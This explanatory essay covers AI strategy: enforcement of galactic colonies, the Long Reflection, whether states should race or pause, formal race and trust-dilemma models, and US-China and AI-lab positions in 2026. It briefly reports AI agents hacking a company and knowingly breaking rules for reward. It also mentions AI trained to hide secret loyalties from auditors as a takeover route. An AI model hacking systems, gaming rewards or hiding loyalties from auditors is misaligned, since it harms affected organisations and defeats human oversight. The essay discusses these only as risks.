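A bug shared by every nightwatchman would endanger every colony at once. People could build several different designs, but Forethought points out that this makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw. If every colony uses the same design, there is a 1 per cent chance that all of them are unprotected. If ten independent designs are each used in a tenth of the colonies, the chance that some colonies are unprotected rises to almost 10 per cent. If a single unprotected colony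 could destroy the whole galaxy, variety would make the risk of that nearly ten times greater. If an unprotected colony could harm only its own people, variety would leave the expected damage the same but make it much less likely that all the colonies are harmed at once.

Nightwatchmen would also have to spy on people a good deal, perhaps by monitoring every large industrial facility. Forethought suggests that they could switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect each other, though nothing would then stop the inhabitants of a galaxy from torturing each other. Forethought would not trust any present government with this much power, and says it would probably oppose the proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow rules.

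But the plan does nothing to end a contest in the solar system. The nightwatchmen have to leave with the first dangerous probes, because nightwatchmen sent later might never catch up with or overpower a colony that had started without them. So before anyone leaves, somebody must already be able to stop every country from launching probes without nightwatchmen. That could be a group of powers bound by a treaty or the victor of the contest.

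### The Long Reflection and viatopia

People might instead wait before dividing anything. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord describes three stages for humanity. First, humanity reduces the risk of destroying itself to a low level and keeps it there. Next, in the Long Reflection, people discuss what kind of future would be best, and only then do they try to achieve it. Ordinary life would go on during the Long Reflection, and people would avoid only bold, irreversible steps. Karnofsky hopes that it would end in the fairest compromise between different points of view, and that advanced technology would help people think better than they can now. He admits that nobody has worked out much of the detail.

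MacAskill's looser idea is "viatopia", a society that is on course for a future close to the best possible one, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. It might have a low risk of catastrophe, power spread among many groups, and good ways for them to argue and bargain. The Long Reflection would be one kind of viatopia, but so could a society that kept changing and settled some questions along the way. Forethought recommends steps in this direction, such as preventing any single country from dominating the world after AGI. Several countries could build AGI together, or democracies other than the United States could become more important in the chip supply chain. Forethought warns that measures like these could also make an arms race worse.

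The main argument for waiting is that people have often been wrong about morality. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever gets to space first will probably make serious moral mistakes. Settlers might take factory farming with them, for example, or violate the rights of digital minds. A mistake on Earth can be corrected later, but it would be much harder to correct once probes had carried it to a billion stars.

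Waiting gives up very little territory. Even at the speed of light, nothing we send out now could reach a galaxy more than about 16.5 billion light years away, and the expansion of the universe reduces that distance by about one light year every year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by about one part in 5.5 billion a year, so a delay of 10,000 years would put about two millionths of it out of reach. For anyone who cared mainly about the long run, even a slight improvement in the future from reflection would easily outweigh that loss.

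The greater danger is that the pause would fail. If it had a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down each year, the chance of it breaking down within 1,000 years would be 63 per cent. For a pause of 10,000 years to be 99 per cent safe, the annual risk would have to be about one in a million. Ord has good reason to put safety before reflection, but no international agreement has ever been that reliable. A shorter pause could tolerate a higher annual risk, and even a century might be enough to avoid some serious mistakes.

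### Who decides, and who enforces the wait

A reflection needs a way to decide whose views count. If digital people could take part, a country might create billions of them who agreed with it. Banning the creation of digital people until the discussion was over would already settle an important question against people who wanted to become digital, some of whom would die of old age while they waited. Karnofsky says even a detail like which kinds of digital people come first could be enormously important.

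People might also still disagree after a long reflection. Greenblatt expects reflection to bring thoughtful people's views closer together. MacAskill is more doubtful that most people would come to hold the right moral views and want to act on them, and he puts more hope in trade between people with different values. Some people would refuse to reconsider, and could ask their AI to protect their beliefs from doubt. If views did not converge, the parties would have to negotiate how to divide resources. They would have a better idea of what they wanted, which could make trade easier, but they would still need a way to enforce the agreement.

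Robin Hanson thinks the whole idea is bad. In an October 2021 blog post, he argued that many small changes in what people do and want often add up, within a few decades, to a change that would be extremely hard to reverse. To prevent all such changes for centuries, a central authority would have to interfere in people's lives far more than it would to prevent nuclear war or a pandemic. Hanson says this would deserve to be called "world government". He also fears that the reflection would never end. People would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal, and if the rules required a strong consensus to end the reflection, a small group could prolong it forever.

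Ord and Karnofsky could reply that they want to stop only a few kinds of irreversible step. Banning interstellar probes would affect hardly anyone's daily life, and inspectors could watch for large launches. But a country could create millions of digital people inside an ordinary-looking data centre, so enforcing a ban on that would require inspectors wherever there was a lot of computing power. Hanson's point about culture would also still apply, because a century of free discussion, new inventions and changing customs could settle a great deal without anyone taking a bold step. A pause that allowed those changes would not keep every option open, and preventing them would require the kind of government Hanson describes.

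His worry about a pause that never ends is harder to answer. A fixed end date would help, but it would also give every power a reason to prepare for a contest that might start the next day. Releasing resources gradually, as the *AI 2040* supplement suggests, might be better. People could then settle part of space, learn from the results and keep arguing about the rest, and no single date would matter so much.

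### Whether an enforced peace differs from victory

Negotiation and reflection both seem to need an enforcer that no party can resist. Bostrom's term "singleton" covers such a world order whether it comes from a treaty or a conquest. If several powers agreed to put a nightwatchman on every probe, a person born in a distant colony could not tell this from a history in which a single victor had done the same thing with the same rules.

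The two would probably choose different rules, though. Unlike a victor, powers that distrust each other have a reason to want a weak enforcer with a short list of duties, in case a rival gains control of it. But such an enforcer protects the parties to the treaty more than it protects their subjects. Dictators could agree to leave each other alone and each rule a region of space forever. They would probably resist any rule about human rights, whereas an alliance of democracies that won outright could impose one.

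How long each party can still back out also matters. During most of Plan A, each government keeps its own army, companies and data centres, and can leave if the other side abuses the agreement. This makes the arrangement fragile, but also different from conquest. Once governments give control of their weapons to AI that none of them can overrule, they can no longer leave, and their safety depends on what the rules allow and who can change them. Bad rules may last forever if every party has to approve a change, but if a majority is enough, a coalition with a lasting majority could rewrite the rules in its own favour. It would then have much the same power as a victor.

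## Whether to race or to slow down before the technology exists

Before highly advanced technology exists, governments and companies can affect how it is developed. They can hurry so that a careful country develops it first, or slow down so that nobody develops it unprepared. In his 2021 Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky calls these the competition frame and the caution frame, and observes that people who hold one often think the measures favoured by the other side do harm.

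### What each frame recommends

The caution frame follows from Karnofsky's ranking of misaligned AI and a contest between mature powers as the two worst transitions. If that ranking is right, the most important factors are how carefully people develop the technology and whether the main powers trust each other enough to take their time. He suggests creating AI versions of Pugwash, an international conference that aims to reduce the risk of war, and opposing hawkish foreign policy. He would also discourage governments and investors from pouring money into AI research, and ask AI companies to think harder before they publish or scale up their work.

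In the competition frame, who makes the decisions matters most. If one country develops PASTA first, its government may decide how to regulate an explosion of new technology. People who think this way want more AI investment in less authoritarian countries, or want to speed up the companies with the wisest leaders.

Neither frame implies a particular policy. A cautious person might favour moving fast now if that gave one country enough of a lead to slow down later. Karnofsky took both frames seriously and was quite unsure which was more helpful.

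### What a lead could buy

A government can be careful only if no rival is about to overtake it. Forethought therefore lists a long lead among the ways to slow down an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. The United States might gain such a lead by investing heavily, protecting its models from theft, attracting Chinese researchers and restricting chip exports. At the crucial time, it could then keep people involved in every important decision. It could also avoid pooling several companies' computers, a step that would quickly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs.

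Karnofsky's example of a government that uses its head start to prevent the contest depends on a lead like this. Losing the race could start the contest, because if an authoritarian government got ahead and seemed to want permanent rule, other countries would have strong reason to resist and to build the same technology as fast as they could.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that America should compete fiercely, spend part of its lead on extra alignment work, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues point out that for this to work, China would have to refrain from attacking before America finished. America would then have to intimidate or disarm China without unacceptable consequences, and its government would have to care about safety once it was ahead. They doubt that the Trump administration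 would. An American monopoly could also empower a dictator inside America.

Racing can also shrink the lead that justifies it. Suppose America is a year ahead, but its racing provokes China to race too, and both countries progress twice as fast. The same gap in technology then amounts to only six months, and both have less time to study what they are building.

How much extra risk a lead is worth depends on how much it improves prospects if AI is aligned. The earlier test of the ranking used invented values of 0.6 for an agreement, 0.305 for a contest and 0.2 for misaligned AI. Suppose that without a race the chance of misaligned AI is 5 per cent. Suppose also that if AI is aligned, there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody careful gets far enough ahead to bring about an agreement, and that otherwise a contest follows.

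If racing raised that 30 per cent to 60, it would be worth doing as long as the chance of misaligned AI stayed below about 35 per cent. If racing raised it only to 40, the limit would be about 18 per cent. For someone who thinks misaligned AI is worth nothing, the limits are 22 and 12 per cent. If rivals came to expect domination and stopped negotiating, making an agreement less likely, racing would be a mistake even with no extra risk of misalignment.

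### Karnofsky's case against the competition frame

Karnofsky expects people to overrate the competition frame, for four reasons:

- People get more excited about helping the good guys beat the bad guys than about helping everyone avoid an impersonal disaster.
- They tend to be overconfident about who the good guys are.
- Speeding up a country's or company's AI is lucrative and exciting, and urging caution is much less so.
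- Misaligned AI and adversarial technological maturity are abstract, while falling behind a frightening rival is easy to fear.

Most of these points explain why people might hold the view, and would be just as true if the view were correct. People also find it exciting to defend their country against an invasion, but their excitement isn't evidence that no invasion will come. People may also favor caution for poor reasons. For example, someone who hates conflict might trust treaties too much.

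Overconfidence about which side is good matters because it makes winning a race seem more valuable than it is. Suppose a good leader is worth 10 units more than a bad one. Someone who is 90 per cent sure which side is good would expect to gain 8 units by making that side win instead of the other. If they should be only 60 per cent sure, the expected gain is 2 units.

This argument is weaker when the choice is between a democracy and a dictatorship. In his later Cold Takes overview, Karnofsky says it is arguably pretty clear that non-authoritarian countries would be better. The argument is stronger when the choice is between companies. He has seen two companies each say that it must build transformative AI before the other does. He suggests giving more trust to those willing to hurt their own chances of leading in order to reduce everyone's risk of catastrophe.

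Money and excitement also affect where one more person can help. If investors will pay to speed up AI anyway, an extra person working on that may add little, and could help more with the less rewarding work that few people do. But this does not show which frame is right.

Karnofsky makes his better arguments in a footnote to the overview. He worries that American policymakers who learned how important AI is would think only about competition. They might start a national project that took few precautions and prompted other governments to start their own. Some of those governments might find it easier than America would to raise enormous sums quickly, so America might have a better chance of leading if most research stayed in private companies.

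### The difficulty of alignment

Karnofsky thinks the choice between racing and slowing down depends heavily on how hard alignment is. People who think it is very hard tend to favour caution, because haste makes the worst outcome more likely. People who think it is easy expect whoever builds advanced AI first to use it effectively, so they care more about who that is.

In 2021 there was almost no agreement on this. Answers to the informal survey covered almost the whole range. Karnofsky also cites a private survey that asked about the chance of "doom" from misaligned AI before 2070. Its answers ranged from less than 1 per cent to more than 50 per cent, and he thought there were very thoughtful people at both ends.

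Later evidence has not settled the matter. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also cite August 2026 reports on OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face, as evidence that current systems knowingly break rules to get reward. Such behaviour shows that alignment is unfinished, but not how hard it would be to finish.

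Easy alignment would remove only one of the caution frame's two main concerns, so someone certain that alignment would succeed could still want rivals to slow down and negotiate.

### A model of teams that cut corners

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how competition affects safety, in which n teams try to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

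Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se. But the team has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

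s = µ/(en)

unless this is more than 1, in which case every team chooses complete safety. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger µ increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second-best team, Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team would have to reduce its own safety to just below s − Δ. It would rather lose if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.3, that level is 0.3 when enmity is 1 and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5.

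A longer lead increases safety, which partly supports the case for getting ahead, but it helps less when rivals dread the leader's victory. A country that extends its lead by threatening to dominate everyone could end up less safe than before.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
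| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, the race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Information adds danger because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners on safety, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. But full information can be safer than partial information. With two teams, enmity of 0.5 and µ equal to 1, the risk is 56 per cent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 per cent if each knows both teams' capabilities.

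Adding teams can also occasionally reduce the risk. When enmity is 1, µ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They warn that keeping capabilities secret, which can make a race safer, also makes trust harder to build. Treaty inspectors might likewise reveal that two countries are nearly level, which is dangerous in an unrestricted race, but without inspectors neither country could trust an agreement to stop racing.

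The model leaves out any chance to negotiate or attack. It also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's success. A government that feared extinction more than defeat would take fewer risks than the table suggests.

### Whether the reasons for racing defeat themselves

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept the usual assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that they imply racing is too dangerous. One assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. The other is that states are rational, understand this advantage, and care above all about survival.

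On these assumptions, a government should see a rival's project as a threat to its own existence, and it might attack data centres or chip factories before the project is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike that it hopes will not lead to nuclear war. American advocates have given other countries reason to worry. Katzke and Futerman quote a 2024 essay in which Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted democracies to achieve "robust military superiority" and spoke of an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

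Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because China can keep up if its spies can steal American research and has more reason to attack if they can't. Katzke and Futerman see three ways America might avoid an attack, each with a problem. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then America would have no need to race. America might hide its project, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither country had time to spare for safety.

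Suppose America finished anyway. Its advantage would be decisive only if its AI were far ahead of every other AI as well as every army. Such a lead would suggest that the AI had improved extremely fast, leaving its developers little time to learn how to control it. If they did control it, a few officials or executives would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that America had over China.

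Davidson argues that the possibility of a human takeover also makes people keener to race, because the winner might personally gain the power to dominate the world and the losers might have to live under that person's rule. He expects that anyone planning such a takeover would also make misaligned AI more likely, for example by training AI systems to hide secret loyalties from auditors. Alignment audits and better security would help against both dangers. He guesses that a single centralised project would make human takeover more likely but misaligned AI less likely.

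Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability q can expect 10q from holding back and 2q + (1 − q) from racing. Holding back is better if q is more than one in nine, so inspections would not have to be close to perfect.

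That result depends on racing alone being worth little. If it were worth 9 instead of 2, each side would have to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back. At 9.9, the threshold would be about 91 per cent. Above 10, the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races whatever it expects the other to do. Katzke and Futerman argue that the three dangers keep the value of racing alone low, but a government confident in its secrecy and its engineers might disagree.

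Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state would race. America thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it will lose control of its AI if it builds one, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. If America considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will go ahead despite the danger to everyone. Inspections would change its decision only if they reduced the chance of China building one to less than 10 per cent.

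They are optimistic about inspections because the largest data centres are hard to hide, as Plan A also assumes, and could be kept separate from military computers. They acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many places or needed much less computing power.

Their argument applies only to people who expect a decisive advantage. If AI increases military power gradually, they think other states could probably keep up. Racing would then be unlikely to give anyone permanent dominance, but it might bring several powers to advanced technology at about the same time, and so lead to adversarial technological maturity.

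### When both sides would choose to pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026; not peer reviewed) examines when states would pause out of self-interest. In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state that raced wins, there is a 15 per cent chance that everyone loses control of its AI. A state that paused can still win later, and safely.

A safe win is worth 1 and loss of control is worth −C, where C can be more than 1. The winner's advantage, W, is 1 if the loser gets nothing and 0 if it does just as well as the winner. The last variable, σ, measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Their formulas give these values of C for two equally capable states:

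| | A pause by both becomes stable | Each pauses whatever the other does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. In between, each will pause if it expects the other to, so Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma holds for only some values of C.

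The second row shows how a promise to share could help. Forethought suggests that America could promise to share the benefits of superintelligence and respect China's sovereignty. It argues that when the benefits are very large, getting 80 per cent of them is much better than an 80 per cent chance of getting them all. If China believed the promise, W would fall and both countries would have less reason to race. But America would have to keep the promise after winning, when China could no longer enforce it.

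A large lead can make a pause less stable. Suppose one state would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and C is 2, with W and σ as in the first row. The leader does best to pause whatever its rival does. The follower does best to race, because racing against a leader that has paused raises its chance of winning from 10 per cent to about 33 per cent. So if a country gets ahead in order to be careful, its caution may encourage its rival to race.

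The states in this model choose only once, but Forethought expects each country to discover fairly quickly if the other speeds up, which would let them respond to each other over time. America and China could each promise to limit how much new power generation they build each year, and keep that promise. Cooperation is easier when each side can punish a breach later, but the threat of punishment works badly if a few weeks of cheating are enough to win.

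Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite polls, warnings from scientists, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the government safety institutes founded since then. These examples are weak evidence of a trend in American policy, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

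In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that states deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to disable any project that gets too close to achieving it. They fear that officials in a race might tolerate a "double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

A threat like this could make a pause easier to reach, even if it were not fully reliable. In the trust dilemma, if racing alone is worth 9.9, each side has to be about 91 per cent confident that the other will pause. If the risk of sabotage lowered that value to 5, about 17 per cent confidence would be enough.

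But the threat has to work before a rival finishes, whereas nuclear retaliation comes after an attack. Each government would need to notice the dangerous project in time, be able to stop it, and be willing to accept the consequences. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop such a project, and cite differing views, including a RAND commentary and an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If each attack had an 80 per cent chance of delaying a project by three months, the chance of holding it back for a year with four attacks in a row would be only about 41 per cent.

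Bombing data centres would be more reliable but much more dangerous, because America and China both have nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that looks harmless. They cite a RAND working paper on preventive attack and an article by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who say in its title that mutual sabotage "probably won't work". Yet they also think a government might risk nuclear war, as America did in the Cuban missile crisis, if it saw that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The threat of bombing would then be most believable at a late stage, when little time remained to carry it out.

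Even successful deterrence would cause problems later. Both countries would have spent years planning attacks on each other's computers and hiding or protecting their own, so if they did eventually acquire advanced technology, they would already have plans and defences ready for a contest.

### Positions in late 2026

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the politics of AI, as concluding that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. America has not consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports and allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But China might start racing if it came to believe that America was.

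Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Its position resembles that of the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. By Karnofsky's test, a company deserves less trust if it will not risk its place in the race. Anthropic could reply that if it paused alone, a less careful company would take the lead. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, so he has a personal stake in this question.

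In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators to work within AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to the evaluators without waiting for others, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to do the same. These promises do not limit how fast either company develops AI.

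Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

A few days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China. Reuters and Axios reported the plan, and the next exchange was due by November. The plan is closer to what the caution frame recommends, but by early October the two governments had not announced any limits on AI development or a way to verify them.

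The two countries could share safety research without first agreeing to slow down, since neither wants the other to lose control of a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this to the Cold War, when America shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which help prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. They think a country that solved part of the alignment problem should publish the solution, because other countries would probably adopt it. That could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, but it would also give both governments more obedient AI to use against each other.
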